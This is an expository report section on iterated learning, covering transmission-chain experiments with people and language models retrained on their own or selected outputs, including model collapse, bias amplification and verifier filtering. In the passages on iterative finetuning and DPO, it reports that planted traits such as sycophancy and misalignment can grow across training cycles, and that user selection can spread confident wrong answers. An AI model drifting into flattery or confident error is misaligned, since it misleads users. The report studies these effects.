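*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) introduced the method of passing artificial languages down chains of people, which Perfors and Navarro later adapted. When transmission is the only pressure on these languages, they tend to lose distinctions, and one word comes to cover many meanings. A language with a single word for everything is the easiest to learn and pass on without error, but nobody can use it to ask for anything in particular. The number of words also fell steeply in the first part of Perfors and Navarro's chains.

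In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby and colleagues found through simulations and laboratory experiments that structure comes from a trade-off between learning and communication. Learning favours languages that people can compress into a few rules, while communication favours languages that let a partner tell one meaning from another. With learning alone, the language becomes ambiguous. If people only communicate and no newcomers have to learn the language, it can remain a long list of unrelated words. When both pressures apply, languages tend to develop reusable parts, such as one syllable for the colour and another for the shape.

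A copying round has only the first pressure. An assistant that gives everyone the same bland answer is easy to imitate, and copying doesn't penalise it. Users who need an answer to their own question supply the second pressure, and a later section examines its effect on language models. But people can communicate successfully while sharing a mistake, so the need to communicate preserves distinctions without ensuring that the right ones survive.

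### Confident people in a mixed chain

In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, a few rigid learners pulled a whole population towards their view. The researchers also ran a corresponding experiment with people. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 students in Sydney who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired politicians, John Howard and Britain's Gordon Brown. Each person first read a recommendation, chosen at random, from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking.

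About 60% of the Americans took the friend's advice. The Australians mostly ignored it, and 58% chose Turnbull whatever the friend said. The experimenters then built chains on a computer by matching each person's answer with another person who had received that answer as advice. This gives the same result as running the chain live, provided that people respond only to the advice they are given.

In an all-American chain, people answered "Brown" 42% of the time, perhaps because his name was familiar. Once 10% to 20% of the chain was Australian, "Turnbull" became the most common answer. In a chain that was 90% Australian, the Americans answered "Turnbull" 47% of the time. The Australians' answers changed far less when Americans joined them.

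Here the stubborn people were the ones who knew something, and Turnbull did go on to win. But stubborn people who were wrong would have had just as much influence. In further simulations, Navarro and colleagues found that passing more information between learners worsens this imbalance, because it moves open-minded learners a long way and rigid ones hardly at all. They also found that when strongly biased people are spread evenly on both sides, their biases cancel out and the average stays where it was.

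Another 38 Americans had directly stated how likely they thought each option was, and on average they gave Brown 23%. The all-American chain gave Brown nearly twice that. The two groups were different people and the group of 38 was small, but anyone who used the chain to measure what Americans believed would have been misled.

### Reweighting what people pass on

In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), Hardy, Thompson and colleagues measured how sharing judgments affects both accuracy and bias, then tried to remove the bias. People saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers. Some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, so they had reason to hope for more dots of that colour but not to change their answers.

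The first experiment had 2,400 participants, arranged in waves of eight. In the social conditions, each wave learned how many people in the previous wave had given the majority answer. The rewarded colour was the right answer in exactly half of the trials. Participants who had a colour bonus and worked alone chose that colour 56.2% of the time, while those who had the bonus and saw others' answers chose it 61.8% of the time. But those who saw others' answers were also more accurate, with 64.6% correct against 60.8%.

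Their model of a single judgment explains how both can rise together. If $k$ of $n$ earlier people chose green, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{blue})} = \alpha\left(k-\frac{n}{2}\right)+\gamma+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight a person gives to the others, $\gamma$ is the evidence from the dots and $\beta$ is her own bias. Evidence and bias enter the formula in the same way. Whatever people in one wave have in common affects their answers, and through those answers it affects the next wave again, on top of the evidence and bias that the next wave already has. People in the model take the answers at face value and make no allowance for other people's bias.

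The remedy changes which answers the next wave sees. A statistical model estimates each person's bias from their answers to all the pictures, then weights each answer by its probability in the whole population divided by its probability for that person. For example, a woman with a green bonus might call a certain picture green 80% of the time, when the whole population would do so 50% of the time. A green answer from her would get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and a blue answer would get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, because blue is more informative coming from her. The computer draws the displayed answers at random according to these weights.

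Hardy and colleagues tested this on 2,464 people in networks where everyone had a bonus for the same colour. People working alone chose that colour 54.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% in ordinary networks and 54.5% in reweighted networks. Reweighting removed about four-fifths of the bias that networks added, with no clear loss of accuracy. In a third experiment, with 960 people, the most biased participants' answers were the most likely to reach others, and reweighting removed about three-quarters of the added bias.

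These effects were all a few percentage points, in small, simple networks. The method also depends on people having different biases. Half of the networks had a bonus for green and half for blue, so the population was roughly neutral overall. If every network had had a bonus for green, the target would also have been biased towards green, and reweighting would not have removed that bias. For a company with a worldwide pool of raters, the method might correct for one group's preference for long answers, but not for a liking for flattery that most people share.

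### Chains that carry opinions about people

Most of this research concerns languages, shapes and quantities. Smith's (2025) overview of the field, in *Iterated Learning*, lists experiments on language, music, social stereotypes and birdsong, but none on moral judgments or norms. Stereotypes come closest, since words like "arrogant" and "caring" evaluate people as well as describe them.

In *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, Martin, Hutchison and colleagues invented 27 aliens that differed in colour, shape and way of moving. They gave each alien six personality traits at random from a list of 48. A student studied 13 of the aliens and then chose traits for all 27. The next student studied 13 of those descriptions, chosen at random, and did the same. There were 24 chains of seven students each.

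The first students used an average of 39 traits, and the last used 22. In all 24 chains, aliens that looked alike came to have similar characters more often than chance would predict. In one chain, blue aliens ended up mostly sensible and successful, and green ones vulgar. The students' agreement with their predecessors rose from 15% to 46%, but only 13% of the original traits were still with the right alien at the end, about the 12.4% expected from guessing. A developer who took growing agreement between successive models as a sign of progress would have missed this loss of the original information.

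The random traits contained no pattern worth keeping. The learners' bias explains why groups of aliens came to have distinct characters, but probably not why the blue aliens became the sensible ones. That looks like an accident that later learners preserved. Colour carried more of the structure than shape or movement in 17 of the 24 chains. A follow-up, *Context and Perceptual Salience Influence the Formation of Novel Stereotypes* (Hutchison, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), found that the stereotypes people form depend on the context and on which features stand out.

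When the groups are familiar, the content of the stereotypes is predictable too. *Many mickles make a muckle* describes chains that began with personality traits divided evenly between men and women. After four generations of participants had passed the information on from memory, traditional gender stereotypes were widespread. This time the starting data did contain something true, the even division, which the chains did not preserve.

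### From facts to values

The drift can happen even when there is no correct answer to learn. The aliens had no real personalities, but people still converged on characters for them. People's judgments about what is good or helpful also leave plenty of room for a shared bias, so it would be surprising if chains of such judgments didn't drift too.

The remedies are harder to transfer to disputes about values. In Perfors and Navarro's experiment, each person could look at the squares herself, and Australian voters eventually settled who would be prime minister. No similar outcome will settle whether an assistant should put honesty before kindness. The closest substitutes are a person's own experience of how a choice turned out and her reaction when she thinks it over. These are worth collecting because they are partly independent of what others tell her, but she has usually absorbed some of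 her standards from the same people whose judgments she would be checking.

Hardy and colleagues could separate evidence from bias in the dot experiment because they knew how many dots there were. Suppose that raters who see one another's ratings come to prefer frank criticism to reassurance more often than raters who work alone. They may have pooled what each of them had noticed about the benefits of criticism, or they may equally have amplified a shared liking for sounding tough. The ratings would look the same in both cases, and there is no known correct answer to check them against. Hardy and colleagues point out that their reweighting doesn't require a true answer to exist, so it can be used for values, but it then produces a more representative opinion.

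Some of the biases that a human chain reveals may be part of what people value, which is a reason to be less worried. A person who brings a concern for fairness to every new case has an inductive bias that she would probably not want corrected, unlike someone who expects a rising line and is mistaken when it falls. This is not true of the gender chains, since many participants would presumably be embarrassed to learn that the original list was balanced. The argument is also little reassurance about a chain of machines, whose biases come from their architecture and training and need not be anything that people care about.

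The experiments also leave out much of how people pass on values. Participants spent minutes on tasks that mattered little to them, and could not question their predecessors or argue with them. If they could have argued, they might have noticed a drift that people miss when they only copy. But Hardy and colleagues expect social information to have less influence on beliefs tied to people's identities, and in Navarro and colleagues' chains, the people whom others could not influence determined the outcome.

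Researchers could test some of this directly by passing judgments about moral cases down a chain of people. They could then show new participants the first judgments, the last ones and those in between, and give them time and accurate information before asking which they endorse. If participants mostly preferred the first judgments, the chain would have moved away from their values as this report defines them. If they preferred the last ones, that would be weaker evidence that the chain had moved toward their values, because the bias that moved the chain may also affect the participants.

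## Language models trained on their own outputs

Language models are easier to arrange in chains than people are, because researchers can repeat every step and control exactly what each model reads. When each model trains only on its predecessor's text, every round is a copying round, and the model's inductive bias takes the place of the prior in the convergence theorem.

The theorem does not exactly match how language models are trained. It gives every learner the same prior. Developers can imitate this by restarting every round from one base model, but if they continue from the previous round's model, they pass on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as well as its text. The theorem's learners also sample from a posterior, while ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and nobody has established when the two are equivalent. Guo, Wu and Yiu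 (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, therefore call the match a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence.

The way a model generates text can add a further bias. A model draws each word at random according to its probabilities, and developers often set a parameter called temperature below 1, which makes likely words even likelier. If a model gives one word a 90% chance and a rarer alternative 10%, at a temperature of 0.8 it writes the rarer word about 6% of the time. A successor that learned this 6% rate exactly and wrote at the same temperature would use the word about 3% of the time.

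### Collapse, amplification and the priors of GPT-4

In 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes irreversible defects, an effect researchers call model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the models' output becomes narrower and less accurate.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model. Each round started from the same pretrained weights and trained only on text generated by the previous round's model. After ten rounds, the model's perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102, which means that predicting each next word was roughly as hard as choosing among 102 equally likely words. The training text by then contained 59% as many different rare words as at the start.

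Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that if learners share a prior and always adopt the most probable hypothesis, a long chain of them settles on a peak of the prior, though not necessarily the highest one. In the earlier example about level of detail, chance keeps such learners' estimates scattered around the peak, so the result is best read as describing where the chain spends most of its time.

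Ren and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle in which some objects switch on a light. A model read a few examples, wrote down a rule, and used the rule to write examples for the next round. Its weights never changed, so all the learning happened in the prompt. To create a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became more confident that the rule for the screen was "off". When the examples gave only weak evidence against this, the models became nearly certain of it with five of the six versions of the prompt.

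If a chain ends at the prior, researchers can also use it to find out what a model expects. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and that answer, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each topic they studied. GPT-4's expectations mostly resembled those that psychologists had found in people with the same method. It was more accurate than people about how long the pharaohs reigned, which people tend to overestimate. Its median answer for when superhuman AI would arrive was 2042.

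In the coin-flip task, GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips at each step and predicted the number of heads in 100. The computer used that prediction to simulate the next ten flips. Most chains ended close to all heads or all tails, as chains of people do in similar tasks. This result is odd because, read as GPT-4's prior, it would mean that most coins land on the same side every time.

### Random drift and the pull of a bias

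Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, suggested another explanation, in which a chain can reach an extreme even if the model has no prior favoring extremes. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and simply repeats the share of heads it has just seen. After six heads in ten flips, it predicts 60 in 100. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might by chance include seven heads, and the following ten might include eight. Sooner or later all ten come up the same, and from then on the model predicts that side every time.

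The two explanations differ on whether the starting point affects the outcome. A chain that follows a prior ends with the same distribution wherever it begins. If the model only repeats its training data, the chance of ending at all heads equals the share of heads at the start, which is 30% for a chain that starts with three heads in ten.

Cui and Yu varied the starting point for six models. GPT-4o-mini behaved like the model that only repeats its data. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. It was slightly reluctant to predict zero heads, so the chain could get stuck by chance only at all heads, and this result was a very poor guide to what GPT-4o believed about coins. When asked about lifespans, all six models reached similar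 distributions from every start, so a single model may follow a prior on one question and repeat its data on another.

The random movement is sampling drift, which biologists know from small populations, where a rare gene can vanish by luck. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out the theory for simple language models that predict each word from the few before it. If a word makes up a share $p$ of a model's output, a batch of $M$ words drawn independently misses it completely with probability

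$$(1-p)^M.$$

A word's share of the text stays the same on average from round to round. But if each new batch replaces all the old text, a word missing from one batch never comes back. The same arithmetic applies to minority preferences. If one user in 100 wants answers without any humour, a random sample of 25 users will include no such user 78% of the time, and a sample of 250 will include none 8% of the time.

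The example about level of detail can show both sampling drift and bias. A learner without a prior gives the data a weight of 1, so the expected score stays at 80 in every round. But each round adds a variance of 25, so after 16 rounds the score is typically 20 points from 80 and is equally likely to be above or below it. With the prior centred on 20, the expected score falls every round. A developer can therefore tell drift from bias by running several chains from the same start, because drift scatters the chains and bias moves them all in the same direction.

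Both forces weaken when each round passes on more data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in models fitted closely to their data, the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. For a bell curve, the spread shrinks to almost nothing after about as many rounds as there are samples in each round. This happens quickly with 25 samples, but with 50,000 it would take so many rounds that it would hardly matter to a developer.

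Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, argue that much of what researchers describe as drift in model collapse is text adapting to models' preferences. They had pairs of players develop small artificial languages while using them to identify coloured shapes. Two copies of Llama 3 70B developed less varied languages than two people did, and more often gave different things the same label. The model always wrote its most likely word, which left little room for chance, so the difference probably reflects a bias. When a person played with the model, the language was closer to the human ones.

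### Structure that rises and then falls

Guo and colleagues looked in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for the trade-off between learning and communication that Kirby and colleagues had found in people. In each of ten generations, the latest model generated 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them.

They were mainly interested in compositional structure, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "The girl handed her brother an apple" and "The clerk handed the customer a receipt" describe the same kind of event and have the same grammatical form. They scored it by correlating differences in meaning with differences in form. The score averages 0.43 for human text. In the Llama chains, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

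The rise might have come from cleaning up irregular text, so Guo and colleagues also started chains from artificial passages with no irregular forms. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. They attribute the rise to the pressure to be learnable and the fall to the lack of pressure to communicate.

In another condition, a larger model graded each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it could be summarised without losing its meaning. Training on the highest-graded 70% kept the score at 0.48 in the tenth generation. Training on a random 70% left it at 0.33, about the same as with no filter.

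Other features changed in one direction throughout. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common. Rare ones had become regular by the third generation, with "wrung" turning into "wringed", while "went" mostly survived. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic grammatical ones after about nine.

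Sampling drift could explain some of the losses among very rare constructions, but it is too weak to explain the rest. With 50,000 passages per generation, it would typically change the frequency of a feature found in 10% of passages by less than half a percentage point over ten generations. The verbs also became more regular in German and Turkish, as one would expect from a shared bias.

Some of that bias may come from how the models generated text. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, which favours common forms in every round. The structure score peaked in the second generation at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at 1.0. So how quickly the score peaked depended at least partly on temperature, which developers can change.

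The rise and fall may not conflict with the theory of Ren and colleagues, in which a bias grows steadily. A chain can move steadily towards simpler text while a measure of structure rises and then falls. If there is a conflict, one possible explanation is Guo and colleagues' suggestion that training the weights can briefly reorganise a language in a way that learning from a prompt does not.

### Planted traits that mostly fade

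Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers used a small set of examples to train models to have one of seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a blissful mystical tone or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Each model then wrote the training data for the next, which again started from the initial model without the trait.

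GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait. In supervised training on chat answers, traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the blissful tone stayed about as strong as it began, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

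When only 30 or 40 answers passed between models, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 examples of the trait, but it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle in a chain that began with 26. Roe and colleagues then repeated one of the runs in which the trait had grown ten times from the same first model, changing only the random numbers, and the trait grew in none of them. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. When they also retrained the first model, it never grew.

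They ran a similar test with free-standing documents instead of chat answers, which is closer to how models learn from web pages. Three of the traits suited this format. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs across four models. The models that amplified a trait usually wrote less coherently, and one model with the superstition trait ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

### What reconciles the two studies

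Guo and colleagues seem to show that self-training amplifies a model's tendencies, while Roe and colleagues seem to show that it mostly does not. In the chains described so far, both groups restarted from the same model every time, so the way they passed on weights does not explain the difference. In the theorem's terms, the starting model's expectations are the prior.

The two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Guo and colleagues tracked general habits of language, for which a base model already has a prior. Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model lacked. A planted trait corresponds to the users' score of 80, and the initial model's usual behaviour to the prior centred on 20, so according to the theorem the trait should fade. The growth of regular verbs and the decline of the planted bliss trait are then both movements towards the base model.

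The puzzle with the screen fits this too. Ren and colleagues also planted their bias, but they put it in the instructions, which every generation read again, so it belonged to the prior. Roe and colleagues put theirs only in the first set of examples. By the same reasoning, a developer should worry more about a tendency the base model already has than about one that entered once through the data. Roe and colleagues mostly studied the second kind.

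The amount of data passed between models accounts for much of the rest. Suppose half of the training answers show a trait, and each model reproduces exactly the share it was trained on. Over ten cycles, chance variation in which answers are sampled would typically move that share by about 27 percentage points with 30 answers per cycle, but by only 5 points with 1,000. This is consistent with the outcomes of small chains depending on the random numbers while larger chains held steady. Sampling drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on 30 answers is also unstable for other reasons.

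A trait that lasted through the larger chains could still fade over more cycles. The theorem predicts a slower pull towards the prior when learners see more data, and 20 cycles may be too few to notice it. Guo and colleagues similarly saw faster change with less data. The structure score peaked in the first or second generation when they passed on 5,000 passages, and in the third when they passed on 50,000.

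### Preference training that carries its weights forward

Roe and colleagues did find one method that reliably amplified traits. In each cycle, they continued from the previous cycle's weights and used DPO on pairs of answers. They always labeled the latest model's answer as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, without anyone comparing the two answers. This setup imitates users who consistently prefer the newest version.

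Superstitious optimism and the blissful tone grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they became extreme. The answers often stayed coherent, though in some chains the sentences became very short. Roe and colleagues consider this their most worrying result, because the model still seems to work while the trait grows. They did not test sycophancy with DPO, but they name it as a likely candidate for similar growth, since users may consistently reward agreement.

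The formula for preference training given earlier shows why it matters where each cycle starts. Let $R$ be the odds that the latest model gives a superstitious answer, divided by the odds for the initial model. With chosen answers from the one and rejected answers from the other, the data imply a reward of $\log R$ for superstition. If training reaches its optimum, the next value of $R$ is

$$R_{\text{next}} = R^{\,1+1/\beta} \ \text{ when training continues}, \qquad R_{\text{next}} = R^{\,1/\beta} \ \text{ when it restarts}.$$

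Suppose the initial model gives superstitious answers 20% of the time and the first trained model 33%, so that $R$ is 2. With $\beta = 1$, continuing from the latest weights raises the share to 50%, then 80%, then 98%. Restarting from the initial model keeps the share at 33%. The pairs are built the same way in both cases. But a model that restarts learns the difference from scratch each time, while one that continues adds it to what it has already learned.

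With a weaker penalty, the formula predicts growth even with restarts. Roe and colleagues included runs with $\beta = 0.1$, yet restarting removed most of the amplification. The exception was the combination of a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where growth stopped after the second cycle. Most runs were probably too short to approach the optimum that the formula assumes. Restarting therefore looks like a useful precaution, but it might be less effective when training is thorough.

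Ren and colleagues had earlier seen answers grow longer in a more realistic version of DPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on its own answers, with another AI model judging which was more helpful. The answers became much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful. Ren and colleagues treat the growth as a bias in the model that training amplifies, but the judge may have favored long answers, which would also have made the model's answers longer.

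### Replacing old data or keeping them

In most of these chains, each model's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that real training sets tend to grow, with new text added to the old. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. When each new batch replaced the previous data, the error on unseen stories rose along the chain, and an eighth-generation model wrote the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When they kept the original stories and added each new batch, the error stayed level or fell.

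They proved a similar result for chains of linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. Say that the random error in one batch adds one unit of squared error to the model trained on it. If every batch replaces the last, these units add up, and after 100 rounds the error is 100. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round $i$ is only one part in $i$ of the total, so its random error counts for $1/i$ as much, or $1/i^2$ when squared. The sum

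$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots$$

never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are.

Accumulated datasets are also larger, and their size might have explained the advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by replacing the old data with purely model-written sets that grew at the same rate. The error then grows as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$, which is only about 5.2 after 100 rounds but has no limit. Language models trained this way also got worse, though more slowly, so preventing collapse requires keeping the original data as well as adding more.

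Some detail can disappear even when training data accumulates across generations of models. In chains of models that generated faces, broad differences such as gender survived, but glasses and other accessories disappeared.

Accumulation also preserves mistakes. In the example about level of detail, the first model is trained on replies from 25 users, which average 80, and estimates 74. Suppose the company adds 25 of that model's answers to the users' replies and trains a second model on all 50 items. They average 77, and because the larger sample gets a weight of about 0.947, the expected estimate is again 74. However many batches the company adds, the estimate is expected to stay at 74 and no longer move towards 20, but it doesn't get closer to 80 either.

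The models become more confident. After ten rounds the pool holds 250 items, and a learner that treats them all as users' replies has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Only 25 of the items came from users, so the standard deviation should still be 4.7. A system that defers to people when it is uncertain would then have less reason to ask them, although it had learned nothing new about what they want.

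*Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that preventing model collapse may not stop a bias from growing. GPT-2 became steadily more right-leaning as it trained on its own outputs, even when accumulation or another remedy had reduced collapse. The two effects involved different sets of neurons, which suggests that they have different causes. The constant 74 in the example depends on a learner that combines its data and its prior perfectly, which GPT-2 evidently did not do.

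### How much outside data a chain needs

Developers can also mix reference data (data from outside the loop) into every round. Le measured how much this helps in chains of simple models that predict each word from the previous two. The chains began with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table shows the share of distinct rare words still present after 12 rounds, and the results for OPT-125m after ten rounds of training on a different text.

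| Reference data in each round | Rare words in the reference data alone (Darwin) | Rare words kept (Darwin) | Rare words kept (OPT-125m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 15% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 89% |

As with the human replies in the earlier example, the first tenth helps most. The chain keeps more rare words than the reference data supply in any one round, because some from earlier rounds survive copying. Le describes this with

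$$q^{*}=\frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}.$$

Here $q^*$ is the share of knowledge that a chain holds in the long run, $\phi$ is the share that the reference data supply in each round, $\sigma$ is the share of the rest that copying preserves, and $u$ is the share that stops being true between rounds. With $u = 0$ and $\sigma$ set to 0.8 to fit the Darwin chains, the formula gives 47%, 77% and 88%, close to the 49%, 75% and 86% in the table. If $\phi$ is zero and copying is imperfect, the chain eventually loses all its knowledge.

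Le also calculated the effect of sampling drift alone by drawing words at random from each round's text without training a model. The calculation matched the simple models to within three percentage points in every round, so drift without bias was enough to explain their loss of four-fifths of their rare words. For OPT-125m without reference data, the calculation predicted that 33% of rare words would remain, but 59% did. The model's prior probably reduced the loss, because every round restored the pretrained weights, which already held many rare words.

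The required reference share rises when the source text changes between rounds. Le tested this by drawing the source from successive parts of Darwin's book and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. When the whole source was replaced each round, keeping 80% of the rare words required a reference share of about 45%, up from about 30%. The copied text could not contain words that had just appeared in the source.

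Another experiment used the home cities of 2,000 invented people, with 30% reference data. When nobody moved, models that continued from the previous weights gave the correct city 65% of the time, compared with 19% for models that restarted. Restarting may prevent runaway traits, but it also loses what the model learned in earlier rounds. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, the models that continued were still correct more often (28% compared with 12%), but they gave an outdated city 21% of the time, compared with 8% for those that restarted.

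The reference data have so far been taken as given, but people have to produce them. Le also models people who can either find out a fact themselves or ask an AI model, and whose writing trains the next model. If finding out takes effort equal to 30% of the value of a right answer, people keep switching to the AI model as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. The training data fill up with copied answers, and accuracy settles at exactly 70%, which leaves people no better off than without the AI model. If they can check an answer with effort equal to 5% of a right answer's value, and look the fact up themselves when the answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le has tested this only in simulations, but the result gives developers a reason to make answers easy to check.

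## Training on outputs that people or verifiers select

The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. Training on it is therefore a round of selection by users, and their choices are enough to change the end result of repeated rounds.

### How a small share grows

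Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this practice into a mathematical model. In each round, the current system produces $K$ candidates, a user picks one, and the next system trains on the picks. The chance of each pick follows the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to $K$. If the next system reproduces its training data exactly, the share $p_t(x)$ of an output $x$ becomes

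$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times K \times (\text{chance that a user picks } x \text{ from a set that contains it}).$$

An output that users pick one time in $K$ keeps its share, and one that they pick more often grows. As the number of candidates becomes very large, the formula approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ over the current outputs}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every output, so only differences in reward matter. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are of a kind that users prefer to all the others by one point. The odds of such an answer start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72) each round. After five rounds the odds are 1.5 to 1, a share of 60%, and after ten rounds the share is 99.6%. In an unbiased copying chain, the share would stay at 1% on average and might fall to zero by chance.

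With two candidates per choice, the same answer reaches 6% after five rounds, 34% after ten and 99% after twenty. Having fewer candidates slows the process because an output's share can grow by at most a factor of $K$ per round, but the end point is the same.

After $t$ rounds with many candidates, each answer $x$ has a share proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the earlier formula for RLHF with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, although nobody in the loop computes a reward or trains on a rejected answer. The penalty therefore shrinks with each round.

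### Where the selectors' favourites lead

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\times\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first system's outputs reach. The rise stops only when the variance is zero, which means that all remaining outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the system produces only its original top-rated outputs, in their original proportions. If it began with three equally good kinds of answer in the ratio 5:3:2, it ends with that ratio and nothing else.

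The proof assumes unlimited data in every round. With finite batches, sampling drift would also remove some of the answers that tie for first place, leaving even less variety.

Selection also can't increase the share of an output that the system never produces, however high its reward. In practice, the same is nearly true of very rare outputs. If one answer in a million is excellent and the system writes 50,000 candidates per round, there is a 95% chance that a given round contains no excellent answer.

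The "human preferences" in the paper's title are what this report calls judgments. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but so confident that users prefer it to the correct ones by one point. After ten rounds, such answers make up 69% of the output, even though they may have been too rare for anyone to notice in the first model.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated selector kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model was generating almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever object it recognised. Although this reward did not target any particular kind of object, the mix became increasingly uneven because the classifier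 was more confident about some kinds than others.

### A checker that answers only yes or no

Many developers have a program or a person accept or reject each output, without ranking them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect of such a filter when it is somewhat wrong.

In one study of linear regression, a learner estimates the coefficients $\theta^*$ that relate inputs $x$ to a noisy outcome $y$. The first estimate comes from real data. The learner uses its estimate to generate new outcomes, a verifier filters them, and the learner fits its next estimate to those that pass. The learner uses ordinary least squares, which has no prior.

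The verifier believes that the true coefficients lie within a distance $r$ of a point $\theta_c$, and in the model this is correct. It accepts an example if

$$|\,y - x^{\top}\theta_c\,| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The distance from the centre $\theta_c$ to the truth is the verifier's bias, and a smaller radius makes it stricter. It never reveals its centre, but its answers leak that information round by round.

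The version with one unknown number can be applied to the earlier example about level of detail, where the users' target is 80 and the standard deviation is 25, except that the learner now has no prior. The company replaces its users with a checker that accepts scores from 20 to 120, a range centred on 70. If the first model trained on only four users' replies and scored 100, most of the answers the checker rejects are too high, so the accepted ones average 91. With plenty of accepted answers in each round, the later models score 85, 81, 79, 77 and 75, approaching 70.

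The model's error starts at 20 points, falls to between 1 and 2 after three or four rounds, and then grows to 10. A stricter checker that accepts scores from 45 to 95 brings the model to 78 in the first round and 72 in the second. The model approaches 70 faster with the stricter checker, but it ends at 70 with either one.

Yi and colleagues proved the general result for a suitably designed retraining process. There is a number $\rho$ below 1 such that, after $k$ rounds,

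$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\theta_k - \theta_c \rVert^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat\theta_0 - \theta_c \rVert^2 + \text{sampling noise}.$$

The noise term shrinks to zero if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The true coefficients $\theta^*$ do not appear in the bound. The original data affect only the starting distance, whose influence fades, just as the influence of the users' 80 faded in the copying chain. The verifier's centre plays the role that the prior played in that chain.

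A filter with a limit on only one side has no centre, and Yi and colleagues proved that the single-number estimate then drifts away from the limit and never settles. For example, a company that rejected answers for being too short, but never for being too long, would make them longer round after round.

### Less scatter, more bias

A biased checker can still help at first by reducing the random error in an estimate based on little data. An estimate from four users is typically off by 12.5 points. One round with the strict checker reduces the scatter to about 3.6 points but moves the average 7 points below the truth, for a typical error of about 8. With 25 users, the typical error starts at only 5 points, and the same round raises it to about 7. Yi and colleagues derived this tradeoff for regression, where one round of filtering helps if it removes more variance than it adds in bias.

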